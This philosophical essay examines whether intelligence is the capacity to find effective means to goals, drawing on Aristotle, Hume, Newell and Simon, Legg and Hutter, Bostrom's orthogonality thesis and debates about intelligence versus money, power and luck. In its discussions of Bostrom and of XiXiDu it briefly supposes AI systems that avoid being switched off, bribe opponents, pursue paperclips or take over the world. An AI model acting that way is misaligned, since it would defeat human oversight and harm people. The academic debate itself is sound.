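# Intelligence as finding effective means to one's goals, and whether it is enough to solve practical problems

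## The definition and where it comes from

Many philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers define intelligence as the capacity to find effective means to one's goals, whatever those goals are. Philosophers call this capacity instrumental rationality. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a firm or a program. It is instrumentally rational when it chooses means that serve its goals well, given what it knows. By this standard, a surgeon and a poisoner can be equally intelligent if they are equally good at working out how to get what they want.

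The definition seems to imply that an agent with enough intelligence should be able to solve any problem that has a solution. If a problem is solvable, some course of action would solve it. That course of action is an effective means, and intelligence is the capacity to find effective means. By this reasoning, a problem that remains unsolved either has no solution or requires a more intelligent agent.

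A parent has to get a child to nursery school, but the car's battery is dead. The parent works out in about a minute that a repair shop across town sells batteries. The child still cannot get to school unless somebody at the shop answers the telephone, has the right battery in stock, drives out with it and takes payment, all before the school day ends. Whether a more intelligent parent would have done better depends on how much of this sequence one attributes to intelligence, and people who accept the definition disagree about that.

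### Means and ends before AI

An end is something an agent wants, and a means is whatever the agent does or uses to bring it about. Most things people pursue are both. When someone telephones to order a new car battery, the battery is the end that the call serves and a means to a working car. Philosophers call an end a final goal if someone wants it only for its own sake.

The oldest careful account of skill with means is in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle describes cleverness as the ability to take the steps that lead to one's goal and to reach it. He praises cleverness when the goal is noble, but calls it "mere smartness" when the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires good character as well as cleverness, because wickedness distorts a person's view of what is worth aiming at. A clever but bad person can calculate correctly, get what they set out to get, and end up with a great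 evil. Aristotle also saw that success does not prove good thinking, since a person can reach the right result through a false premise or after deliberating far too long. The modern definition of intelligence is much closer to Aristotle's cleverness than to practical wisdom.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes compared thoughts to "scouts, and spies" that range abroad for the desires and find the way to the things desired. He also thought that quickness and steadiness of mind come from desire, so that a man with weak passions is dull. Most later users of the definition have dropped this idea that how well people think depends on how strongly they desire.

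In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued against the view that a rational creature should regulate its actions by reason and subdue any passion that resists. He concluded that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". By passions he meant desires and aversions of every kind, including calm ones. He thought reason could show people that the thing they want does not exist, or that their chosen means will not produce it, and the desire might then fade, but that reason could not show an end to be mistaken in itself. The word "ought" is odd in a sentence that denies reason any authority over ends. Mattey, in notes on the passage, suggests that Hume may have meant only that we ought to regard reason as a slave, since inference is all it does.

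In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant turned the relation between means and ends into a rule. A hypothetical imperative tells people what to do if they have a certain end, such as to replace the battery if they want the car to start. Kant held that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means in their power, so far as reason governs what they do. The rule covers only means within a person's reach, and reasoning alone does not put them there.

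Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, established the idea in social science. In *Economy and Society*, he called an action purposively rational (*zweckrational*) when a person uses expectations about how things and other people will behave as conditions or means for reaching calculated ends. He contrasted it with value-rational action, which a person performs for the sake of an ethical, aesthetic or religious value, regardless of its chance of success. Weber, like Aristotle and Kant, treated skill with means as only one part of rational conduct, while Hume came closest to treating it as all that reason contributes to action.

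### How it became a definition of intelligence

In the late 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, working with the programmer J. C. Shaw, wrote a program called the General Problem Solver. It used a method they named means-ends analysis. The program compares the present state with the goal, picks out a difference between them, and looks for an operation that reduces differences of that type. If it cannot apply the operation yet, it makes the missing condition a new, smaller goal and starts again. The parent with the dead battery is Newell and Simon's illustration. Home and school differ in distance, a car reduces distance, the car needs a battery, and a repair shop has batteries. The shop's staff do not know that the parent needs one, but the parent can tell them by telephone. This reasoning produces a plan, which the parent still has to carry out. In the puzzles and logic exercises that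 the program worked on, carrying out a step took almost no effort.

By 1976 Newell and Simon were describing intelligent behaviour in general as behaviour appropriate to the ends of the system and adapted to its environment, "within some limits of speed and complexity". John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, wrote a definition for lay readers in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), calling intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The phrase "computational part" implies that this ability has other parts, which McCarthy does not list. He also admitted that nobody could yet describe in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent.

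Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards), gives McCarthy's definition as his own in a conversation that AIhub published. But he has worried about the word "goal", because it is unclear how to tell whether a system has one. According to Matuschak's notes on Rich Sutton, his answer borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: a system has a goal when an observer understands it better through its outcomes than through its mechanism. For example, a resident does well to think of a thermostat as trying to keep the room at 20 degrees, while a technician repairing it does better to think about the wiring.

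The most widely quoted version comes from *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), in which Legg and Hutter gathered some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers and looked for common features. They found that the definitions commonly treat intelligence as a property of an individual agent interacting with an environment (everything outside the agent that responds to its actions), relate it to success at some goal, and make it depend on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. In their summary, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They left out learning and understanding because, they argued, an agent would need both to succeed so widely. They also gave the idea a mathematical form in *Universal Intelligence* (2007).

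Philosophers writing about the future of AI then took up the idea. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which he describes as something like instrumental rationality. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Their online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, explains the choice by comparison with engines. A rocket motor and a hamster's muscles have hardly any parts in common, but both count as engines because they turn other forms of energy into motion. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise count anything that does the work of intelligence as intelligent, whatever is inside it. Their examples include the stock market, which predicts share prices, and the chess program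 Stockfish, which steers the game towards checkmate.

### Finding the means, reaching the goal, and scoring well on tests

These definitions sound alike, but some describe an ability to work out what would achieve a goal, and others describe an ability to achieve it. The difference matters when a good plan fails. Suppose two parents with dead batteries reason equally well and make the same telephone call, but one finds the shop closed for an unannounced holiday. On the first reading, which may be called the means-finding reading, the two are equally intelligent. On the second, the success reading, the parent who reached the school showed more of the ability, or at least the closed shop counts against the other parent.

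McCarthy's "computational part" and Bostrom's skill at prediction and planning both fit the means-finding reading. So does Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum's definition, in Legg and Hutter's collection, of intelligence as the power to rapidly find an adequate solution in what looks like an immense space of possibilities. Legg and Hutter's own wording is closer to the success reading. The psychologist Robert Sternberg goes further in that direction, defining "successful intelligence" as a person's skill in achieving whatever they want in life within their social and cultural setting. *Defining Intelligence*, which proposes one scheme for people and machines, describes intelligence as the maximal capacity to complete novel goals successfully. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to the AI researcher Pei Wang, argues that task success should have a slightly larger role in Wang's account,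 which centres on adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources.

Some authors, such as James Albus, also in the collection, take a middle position. Albus defines appropriate action as action that increases the probability of success. By this definition, an intelligent decision can still turn out badly, which seems right. But the probability of success also depends on the agent's resources, so the definition does not settle how much thinking contributes.

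Yudkowsky and Soares's terms "predict" and "steer" cover both readings. Predicting means working something out, while steering, as they describe Stockfish doing it, means bringing about a result. The difference is hard to notice in chess because a program that has found the winning move only needs to announce it, and the rules guarantee that the piece will go there. Someone who has worked out how to fix a problem with a car battery may still be unable to carry out the repair.

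Whether we can infer that a solvable problem will be solved, given enough intelligence, depends on which reading we choose. If intelligence is the ability to find effective means, the most that could follow is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would know what to do. Even that is open to question, and somebody would still have to do it. If intelligence is the ability to succeed, the inference is very nearly true by definition, because an agent that fails at a solvable problem has shown that it lacked some of the ability. But "enough intelligence" then includes everything that success requires, and a gift of a billion dollars would seem to make its recipient more intelligent. The inference persuades mainly when people switch readings partway through, granting that a person or program is superb at working things out and then concluding that it will get what it wants.

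"Intelligence" has a third meaning, which is what intelligence tests measure in people. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what the tests test. Hans Eysenck later distinguished between the biological basis of mental ability, its expression in real life, and performance on tests of cognitive ability. The last of these, called tested cognitive ability here, is by design narrower than success in life. Cyril Burt wrote that psychologists measuring intelligence try to rule out the effects of a child's zeal, interest and industry, all of which help people reach their goals.

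Tested ability also differs from skill at finding means. According to McCarthy, IQ correlates well with various measures of success or failure in people's lives, but we would learn little about computers' usefulness by making them score well on IQ tests. For example, one test item asks a child to repeat a long string of digits. Children's results correlate with their other intellectual abilities, perhaps because the task shows how much a child can keep in mind at once, but the task is trivial for even the most limited computer. Coelho Mollo, in *Intelligent Behaviour*, adds that psychologists have reached no consensus on what the tests measure. Applying the correlation between people's test scores and achievement to a different kind of agent therefore requires an additional argument.

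Coelho Mollo also doubts that intelligence and rationality are the same, and offers four marks of intelligent behaviour instead of a strict definition: it is general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive in the light of past experience. Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the programs that beat leading human players at chess and Go, chose their moves rationally but were useless at everything else, so on this account they were rational in one small domain without being intelligent. Legg and Hutter deal with the same cases by requiring breadth (a "wide range of environments"). The disagreement is largely about which word to use, but it shows that "good at finding means" is incomplete without saying which goals and in what surroundings.

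### Did Bostrom change the meaning?

Critics of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) complain that it shifts between these senses of intelligence. The book argues that AI far beyond human ability might be developed and might pursue goals disastrous for humanity. The critics find three notions of intelligence in it: the ability to perform the whole range of human cognitive tasks; a single quantity that can rise or fall, rather like an IQ score; and the skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning from Bostrom's 2012 paper. They argue that different steps of the argument need different notions. Rapid self-improvement is easiest to believe if intelligence is one quantity that feeds its own growth. Mastery of science, persuasion and hacking follows most readily if intelligence means every human cognitive skill. An absurd final goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible,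 is easiest to believe of an agent whose intelligence is only skill at finding means to its goals.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a similar objection by distinguishing two notions of intelligence. They reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk (risk to the survival of humanity) from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They argue that the first premise relies on general intelligence, because Bostrom's book describes a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The second relies on instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises,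 the conclusion does not follow.

The critics are right that the wording varies, but it is less clear how serious a problem this is, because one of these capacities might lead to the others. An agent with great skill at finding means, across many kinds of situation, would have reason to learn chemistry or rhetoric whenever its goal called for them. Self-improvement also need not depend on a single quantity, since a system could improve several abilities together. But these are claims about how abilities are related, and they need evidence that choosing a definition cannot supply.

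### The choice of ends

Bostrom deliberately excludes the choice of ends from his definition of intelligence. The 2012 paper proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. There are small exceptions, since a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. To distinguish intelligence from richer notions of rationality, Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought such a preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man need not be unintelligent, since he might plan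 flawlessly around his preference. Bostrom prefers the thin notion for a practical reason, which is that predicting what a system will do requires knowing how well it pursues its goals, and whether those goals are wise is a separate matter.

Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same conclusion by asking how to grade each half of intelligence, prediction and steering. Predictions can all be checked against the same reality, so a forecaster can be scored by the probability they gave to what happened. Good forecasters with the same information therefore tend to agree. Steering can be graded only once a goal is specified. If Alice likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, and Bob's tastes are the reverse, then ending up with a pineapple pizza means that Alice steered badly or that Bob steered well. Similarly, skilled generals on opposite sides of a war steer toward different outcomes.

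Müller and Cannon object that an agent with general intelligence would not take its goals as given. Human beings reflect on their goals, sometimes revise them, and act on the revision, so an intellect that surpasses human beings in virtually every domain should be able to do so too. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep asking what the problem now is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They argue that a Go program that thinks only about moves on the board threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to think about things outside the game and notice, for instance, that it cannot win if someone switches it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. They think it would be arbitrary to suppose that a program could notice these things but not that some things matter more than winning at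 Go.

Bostrom had anticipated this kind of objection and replied that judging ends may be a different capacity from finding means. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them feels moved to act on them, an agent could have flawless instrumental rationality and still lack whatever other faculty is needed to grasp them. Aristotle similarly held that cleverness serves good and bad aims alike, and that seeing which aims are good requires something else.

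Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies differently and denies that there is any intelligence besides the instrumental sort. A superintelligent agent could reflect on its final goal, but to decide whether another goal would be better it needs a standard, and until it changes its mind its only standard is the goal it already holds. A machine that wants paperclips and is considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead will therefore compare how many paperclips each choice would produce. Usually it will keep its goal. It would switch if a more powerful agent offered it enough paperclips to do so, because switching would then serve the old goal. As for the arbitrary line, Häggström points out that intelligence also consists in *not* accepting falsehoods. A very intelligent agent can consider the proposition that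 the moon is made of green cheese, and will reject it. If "better" means "better for winning at Go", the Go program can likewise consider and reject the claim that keeping promises is better than breaking them, other things being equal.

Häggström concedes that this argument fails if three disputed claims in moral philosophy are all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that knowing them compels an agent to act on them. He doubts that all three are true together but does not claim to refute the combination, and he admits that it is somewhat circular to assume from the start that an agent can have a fixed final goal.

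People revise their goals, which shows that a single creature can both find means and judge ends. Müller and Cannon also need evidence that one capacity does both, or that getting better at one makes people better at the other. Their general is not a clear example of judging ends either. Giving up a battle to win the war is skill with means, and so is giving up on the car and taking the child to school by bus. They need a general who asks whether the war is worth winning, and whether to call that intelligence or wisdom is partly a decision about words. Even if we call it intelligence, this does not support the inference that a solvable problem will be solved, because that inference concerns agents whose goal is already settled. For example, a parent who has thought deeply about whether her child ought to go to nursery school, and rightly concluded that she should, still needs a working car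 battery to drive her there.

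## Telling intelligence apart from money, power and luck

The success reading implies that a spare battery in the garage or a rich uncle would make the parent with the dead car more intelligent. Few people want to use the word that way, so supporters of this reading have tried to narrow it to exclude money, power and luck.

### A billion dollars

Michael Aird raised the problem in *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources*, an online essay about Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions. If someone gave Aird a billion dollars, his ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments would increase enormously, but what people normally call his intelligence need not change. He might become more intelligent by spending some of the money on courses, or by retiring to study all day, but he could also just pay people to do things. Aird adds that physical strength, attractiveness,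 charisma and friends in high places also help with all sorts of goals without counting as intelligence.

A commenter answered that money is part of the environment, not the agent. This reply relies on the mathematical version of Legg and Hutter's definition, which treats an agent as a policy, a complete rule for what the agent does after each thing it might observe. A policy's score is the sum of the average rewards it would collect in every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments given more weight. Some of these environments give the agent a fortune and others give it nothing, but every policy faces the same mixture, so a fortune cannot raise one policy's score above another's. The agent brings only its way of reasoning to each new environment. On this view, Aird confused the power to achieve many goals in one fixed environment with the ability to do well in many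 environments.

Aird agreed that intelligence probably helps in more environments than money does. A billion US dollars would have been useless before about 1700. But Legg and Hutter's informal definition requires only a "wide range" of environments, and a billion dollars would have helped anyone, in any job or country between 1900 and 2020, with most of their goals. Some of what people do count as intelligence is useful in far fewer environments. Factual knowledge usually counts, but knowing when each American president was born and died rarely helps.

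He also thought the reply dealt with wealth better than with strength or charisma. We naturally describe strength and charisma as properties of a person, and they stay with the person from one job to the next. We could class a strong back as part of the environment, but then it is hard to see why a good memory should not be classed there too, since both depend on the same human body.

The commenter finally answered that Legg and Hutter's mathematics is a way to rate learning algorithms. An algorithm might in a sense be charismatic, since it can have social skills built in or learn them quickly, but it cannot be physically strong, because a strong arm belongs to the world the algorithm operates in. The commenter admitted that the distinction is less clear when the agent is itself part of the physical world, as every real agent is. Aird concluded that the definition works under these assumptions,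 but that the informal version leaves them out. He did not think the omission mattered much, because people already know roughly what "intelligence" means and will not count wealth as part of it.

The omission matters more when someone infers that enough intelligence will solve any solvable problem. The mathematical version excludes money by adding up results over all environments, so a high score means that an agent does well across the whole mixture, not that it will succeed in the particular environment it is in. An agent with the highest possible score could still have no money, no telephone and a dead car. Anyone who uses the mathematical version to exclude a billion dollars from intelligence therefore cannot also claim that enough intelligence guarantees success in a particular situation.

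A short result in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) helps to separate what money contributes from what intelligence contributes. Let Π₁ be the set of policies that an agent can carry out with what it has, and let Π₂ be the larger set that it can carry out after receiving some money. Suppose that every old policy remains available, costs nothing extra and is worth as much as before. Then

best expected value in Π₂ ≥ best expected value in Π₁.

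Having more options cannot make the best one worse, but it may not make it better either, and the agent may not use the new options well. Suppose a parent without cash has at best a 60 per cent chance of getting the child to school, by asking the neighbours for a lift, and having the taxi fare would raise that to 95 per cent. A parent who has the fare but never thinks of taxis stays at 60 per cent, or does worse if they spend the morning trying to push-start the car. Money raises the best available chance, and good thinking brings the parent closer to achieving it. Over a longer period, good thinking can also raise the best available chance, because clever people can earn money, but a parent who has to leave in ten minutes doesn't have time for that.

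### Stalin and the physicists

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran into the same difficulty with power instead of money. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), he recalls being asked what intelligence is and answering that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel considers all three very competent and clever, but not what people have in mind when they imagine a superintelligent AI. He concluded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

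Philosophers define power in nearly the same words as intelligence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes one natural understanding of power as the ability to bring about the outcomes you desire. It also counts gaining money, energy or computing capacity as gaining power, insofar as these make an agent more effective at achieving whatever ends it sets itself.

Patel considers a narrower definition of intelligence as something like skill at manipulating abstract concepts and rotating shapes. He notes that the most powerful people are not the best in the world at this, and that "the physicists are not running the world." He suspects that extreme power is even less closely related to this skill than to height.

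He thinks games have misled us. The designers of Diplomacy and Go set out to isolate and reward strategic reasoning, so the better reasoner tends to win. In the real world, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get lots of people to collaborate with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and that government gives him a lot of authority.

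Patel also distinguishes individuals from groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and lies in an unmarked grave. But eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Britain had many people like Trevithick, which helped it build a global empire. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that IQ correlates only modestly with individuals' incomes but strongly with how well nations do. According to Patel, this is because people in smarter societies cooperate more, save more, and can coordinate to build things like space shuttles.

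Patel applies this to AI. Companies are making AI systems smarter by training them on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and he does not think skill at such tasks is strongly correlated with power. He accepts that an AI could have whatever skills and drives Trump has, but he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. He nonetheless says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), recorded six months later, that he expects superintelligence by 2030.

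One reader of Patel's essay asked in reply whether Trump would achieve more with ten extra IQ points, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The reply is right that intelligence may contribute a great deal to power, alongside charisma, desire for power and tolerance of risk, even if the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Similarly, the tallest people in the world are not the best basketball players, who need other qualities too, even though height helps enormously. But the reply supports Patel on the definition of intelligence, because if charisma and tolerance of risk are separate traits, the ability to achieve one's goals consists of more than intelligence.

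Other readers complained that Patel had made intelligence too narrow by equating it with scientific and technical ability. One argued in a long reply on the Effective Altruism Forum that a brilliant physicist may be an idiot about social matters, and that a politician with great authority may have little idea how he could use it to exploit physics and technology. Among humans, different people have these abilities, so power goes to whoever is best placed to direct the others. An AI could in principle combine a great physicist's understanding with a successful politician's feel for people, and thousands of copies of it could cooperate.

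The objection is right that working out how to win people's trust is a way of finding means, and so belongs to intelligence as much as physics does, but knowing how to win trust is different from having it. A newcomer to a town may know that ten years of prompt repayments would persuade the bank manager to lend, but not have that record. Copies of an AI might partly replace the human collaborators whose trust it would otherwise need, but the number of copies depends on its computing capacity. In the forum reply itself, collective intelligence succeeds when it is combined with "opportunities in the physical world to make use of it".

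Another reader rejected Patel's original definition with a simpler example. If intelligence were the ability to achieve any goal one has, the physicist Edward Witten would have become a world-class sprinter had he been interested in sprinting.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view that AI is something like a separate, superintelligent species. According to a summary of the paper, they distinguish capability from power and argue that human power comes from using tools, not from raw intelligence. Intelligent people invented those tools, but a person can drive a car without being able to invent one, and someone able to invent a car may not have one to drive.

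### Mental abilities, computation and plans

We could restrict "intelligence" to mental or intellectual abilities. This excludes the billion dollars and the strong back, but as Aird points out, someone then has to define "mental". We could instead give examples, such as learning, reasoning and remembering, which Aird finds useful but not fully satisfactory. A list of examples matches the way people talk, but it does not explain what the examples have in common, so it is not much help with an unclear case like charisma. Charisma depends partly on knowing what other people want to hear and partly on having a pleasant voice.

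McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the *computational part* of the ability to achieve goals provides a principle, which the list lacks. By this definition, an agent could be intelligent without achieving anything. When Yudkowsky tied intelligence to steering the future in a 2008 blog post, a reader asked whether Deep Blue would stop being intelligent at chess if no human were there to move its pieces. Yudkowsky asked in return how anyone would tell the difference between a heavy metal box and a Deep Blue that had no means of acting. Another reader joked that a tree near his home was an excellent chess player and merely had no way to communicate.

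The joke is about the evidence for intelligence. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) observes that people judge intelligence largely from behaviour and its consequences, and that without these nobody could know whether a subject was intelligent. But this does not mean that intelligence consists of those consequences, just as a fever can reveal an infection without being the infection. If someone unplugged Deep Blue's screen, the machine would still compute a strong move, and an engineer could find that move in its memory, whereas there is nothing comparable to find in the tree.

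The harder problem is that computing costs money. A chess program can examine more positions on faster hardware, so a definition of intelligence that includes computation lets wealth back in. A comment on Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* suggests a test. If we change an agent's surroundings and leave the agent intact, its wealth will fluctuate but its intelligence will stay the same. The commenter saw that this depends on where we draw the line between the agent and its surroundings. If a man thinks clearly only when he takes a certain drug, we can count the drug as part of his intelligence or as part of his environment, and the choice may be merely conventional. Rented computers raise the same question, and if we count them as part of the agent's intelligence, then having "enough intelligence" can cost money. Either answer will do if we keep to it throughout an argument.

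Aird proposes that intelligence helps an agent both to choose or develop plans that fit its values and to carry them out, while wealth and charisma mainly help with carrying them out. For example, either a billion dollars or better knowledge and reasoning would help a person reduce risks to humanity's survival, but the knowledge and reasoning are much more likely to lead the person to prioritize those risks in the first place. Aird cares about the distinction because many well-meaning agents have plans that do harm. Greater intelligence may help them change those plans, whereas more money may just help them carry the plans out faster.

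This is the most useful of the restrictions, but it needs some adjustment because money can also buy good plans. A rich fool who hires an excellent lawyer gets a better plan without becoming any cleverer. We can say that the fool and the lawyer together make up a more intelligent agent, or that the fool has bought the use of the lawyer's intelligence.

An agent also keeps making choices after the plan is under way. If the mechanic driving across town with the battery finds the road closed, somebody has to think of another route. So the line has to separate the choices an agent makes, at any stage, from everything else that affects the outcome.

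Choosing well also takes more than prediction. *On the universal definition of intelligence* points out that a person should be equally able to predict how their own chess game and a game on television will go, but in their own game they also have to come up with moves. The paper therefore assigns proposing actions to a separate factor called "gainability", the capacity to benefit from using predictions to interact with the environment. It adds that a subject with more possible actions is generally more likely to do well. This is true, but the rich have more possible actions than the poor. To keep wealth from counting as intelligence, we can include the ability to *think of* an action and leave out the ability to pay for it.

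### Dividing by the resources used

In 2008 Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". By optimization he meant steering the world into outcomes that rank high in the agent's preferences. He measured it by the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's standards, as the one the agent brought about. A smaller fraction means more optimization. An outcome among the best 1 in 1,024 counts as ten bits of optimization, because the agent has in effect halved the space of possibilities ten times. "Cross-domain" excludes programs that are good at only one thing. To capture efficiency, Yudkowsky suggested dividing the optimization by the resources used, so that a billionaire who gets no more than anyone else could get with a billion dollars would receive little credit.

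One reader objected that this is not how we use the word. Suppose an AI on a supercomputer thinks at a third-grade level, and an AI on a phone thinks at a second-grade level with a thousandth of the resources. We would still call the first more intelligent, even though it is less efficient.

Division also gives strange results when the method stays the same and only the budget changes. Suppose an agent guesses at random until it finds a good enough outcome. It needs about a thousand guesses, on average, to find a 1-in-1,024 outcome, which scores ten bits, or about 0.01 bits per guess. With a budget of a million guesses, it can find a one-in-a-million outcome, which scores twenty bits but only 0.00002 bits per guess. By this measure, the larger budget makes the agent roughly five hundred times less intelligent.

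The economist Robin Hanson made a more general objection. He thought that dividing by "resources" made little sense and that Yudkowsky needed a production function, a description of how a system's output at a task depends on all of its inputs and features. The marginal return to intelligence is then the rate at which output rises as intelligence increases and the other inputs stay fixed. Hanson admitted that this was hard to apply, because somebody has to decide which tasks and which inputs to group together, and which inputs count as "intelligence". Researchers have studied how people's output varies with IQ, but Hanson did not know how to extend the idea to arbitrary systems.

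Yudkowsky replied that economists can usually rely on market prices, but that these help less when the output is a hypothesis, a new drug design or a plan to rescue an economy, because somebody still has to work out what it is worth. An AI is more like a hedge fund, because it has to value both its resources and its results itself. He also argued that intelligence often changes the production process. Economists tend to measure intermediate tasks that everyone takes for granted, but a creative agent may find a way to reach its final goal without them. Yudkowsky conceded that his own measure had problems too. Hanson answered that even if one measures output in Yudkowsky's way, a production function is far closer to reality than dividing output by resources.

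Hanson was right about dividing achievement by resources. It requires us to add hours, dollars and steel into one total, and it assumes that an equally intelligent agent with twice the resources should achieve twice as much. Yudkowsky's point about redrawing the process also matters, because someone who studies how batteries, petrol and drivers combine to produce journeys to school may never consider teaching the child at home. But home teaching has its own inputs, such as a parent who is free all day. An intelligent agent can often substitute an input it has for one it lacks, which raises the marginal return to intelligence without making the other inputs unnecessary.

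More recent definitions keep the idea of efficiency but drop the single total. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* describes the work of the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". Chollet argues that extensive training or built-in knowledge can make a system good at a task and so hide how poorly it generalizes. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines intelligence as a resource-bounded capacity to acquire, compress and use internal structure that improves prediction, control and robustness. This definition assumes finite energy, time and memory but does not divide by them.

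A simpler way to deal with resources is to give everyone the same amount. Intelligence testers do this when they fix the time and forbid calculators. Organizers of computer Go contests often let entrants bring their own hardware, so a win may reflect a better program or a more expensive machine. When resources are equal, we learn who does better with that amount, but the order might change with a different amount. A slow, careful planner may lose to a quick one when both have a minute and win when both have a week.

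### Luck and blind procedure

People with equal resources can still differ in luck. In *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, Guan describes two people who succeed without showing intelligence. A homeowner makes a lot of money because house prices in the neighbourhood happen to rise, and a pupil solves a mathematics problem by blindly following the procedure the teacher taught.

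Guan uses these cases against the claim that intelligence is nothing more than instrumental rationality. Guan roughly takes an agent to be instrumentally rational if its actions in its environment score above some threshold, which is close to the success reading. One can refine this by scoring the agent in chosen test environments instead of its actual one, as the commenter who answered Aird did by averaging over environments. One can also count only certain aspects of the agent, as the restriction to mental abilities does. Guan argues that no such refinement avoids all the counterexamples, and proposes that intelligence comes from a network of motivations and an ability to adapt.

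Testing in different environments easily settles the homeowner's case, because the same person would have lost money in a street where prices fell. The pupil's case is harder. A small change to the problem will often expose someone who does not understand the procedure, but some procedures, such as long division, work for every problem of their type, so a pupil who follows one faithfully will always be right. The intelligence then lies mostly with whoever invented the procedure. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* made a similar remark about pinball, where the ball reliably ends up in the hole at the bottom, writing that the genius is in making a pinball machine that works. The pupil has an effective means without having shown any ability to find one, and that means may be all the pupil needs for a problem that somebody else has already solved.

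Luck is especially hard to detect in war and politics, where nobody can run the contest again. One reader of Patel's essay objected to drawing any lesson from Stalin, because some other ambitious person might have led the Soviet Union if events had gone slightly differently. Readers of *The Futility of Intelligence*, an essay by the pseudonymous XiXiDu, discussed how to tell a skilled general from a lucky one. Suppose a general wins four evenly matched battles in a row and afterwards explains how he did it. One in sixteen equally competent generals would have the same record by chance.

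One reader reasoned that if skill and luck were equally likely to begin with, the general is almost certainly skilled. If a skilled general always wins and an ordinary one wins half the time, the probability of skill after four victories is 16/17, or about 94 per cent. Another reader asked how anyone could know that skill and luck were equally likely. If only one general in a hundred has this kind of skill, the probability after the same four victories is about 14 per cent. And if nobody has it, some generals will still have perfect records, and those are the ones who become famous. Investment companies take advantage of this by starting many funds, quietly closing the bad ones and advertising the rest.

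More victories would be stronger evidence, but battles are expensive. The first reader also suggested looking at the general's grades at West Point, his skill at wargames, what other generals thought of his tactics, and whether a meteorite had struck the enemy's command centre. The first three are evidence about how well the general thinks, and one could collect them even about a general who had lost.

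### Does intelligence explain success?

XiXiDu's essay also questions whether it explains anything to say that someone succeeded because they were intelligent. XiXiDu thinks people often use the word to cover up ignorance of how something would happen, and proposes two exercises. The first is to delete the word. Shortening the claim that an AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and so take over the world to the claim that an AI will take over the world by inventing nanotechnology seems to lose nothing. The second is to replace "intelligence" with "magic" and see whether the sentence conveys any less.

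A commenter replied that "The cheetah will win the race, because it is very fast" is a real explanation, although it leaves out the animal's muscles and metabolism. The cheetah might instead have won because it had a head start or because its competitors were not trying. Similarly, saying that General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent attributes his victories to tactical genius rather than to overwhelming numbers, better technology or luck. We also do not always need the lowest level of explanation, just as we do not expect a history of the First World War to begin with electrons.

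This reply answers XiXiDu, but anyone who holds the success reading can't use it. If intelligence is whatever enables a general to win, it includes overwhelming numbers and better technology. "Lee won because he was intelligent" then rules out none of the alternative explanations and means only that Lee won because he was able to win. The explanation is informative only if intelligence is one of several causes of success, so that a general can have it and still lose.

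It is still harder to establish than speed. Another commenter pointed out that we can count soldiers and compare weapons before a battle, but it is difficult to measure tactical ability except by having generals fight repeatedly, much as chess players earn their ratings. Even so, a rating based on past games can help predict the results of new ones. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky explains that when he believes Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, is a better player than some lesser grandmaster, he is predicting that Kasparov will win, even though he does not play well enough to predict Kasparov's moves. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport in a strange city can be confident of getting there without being able to guess each turn.

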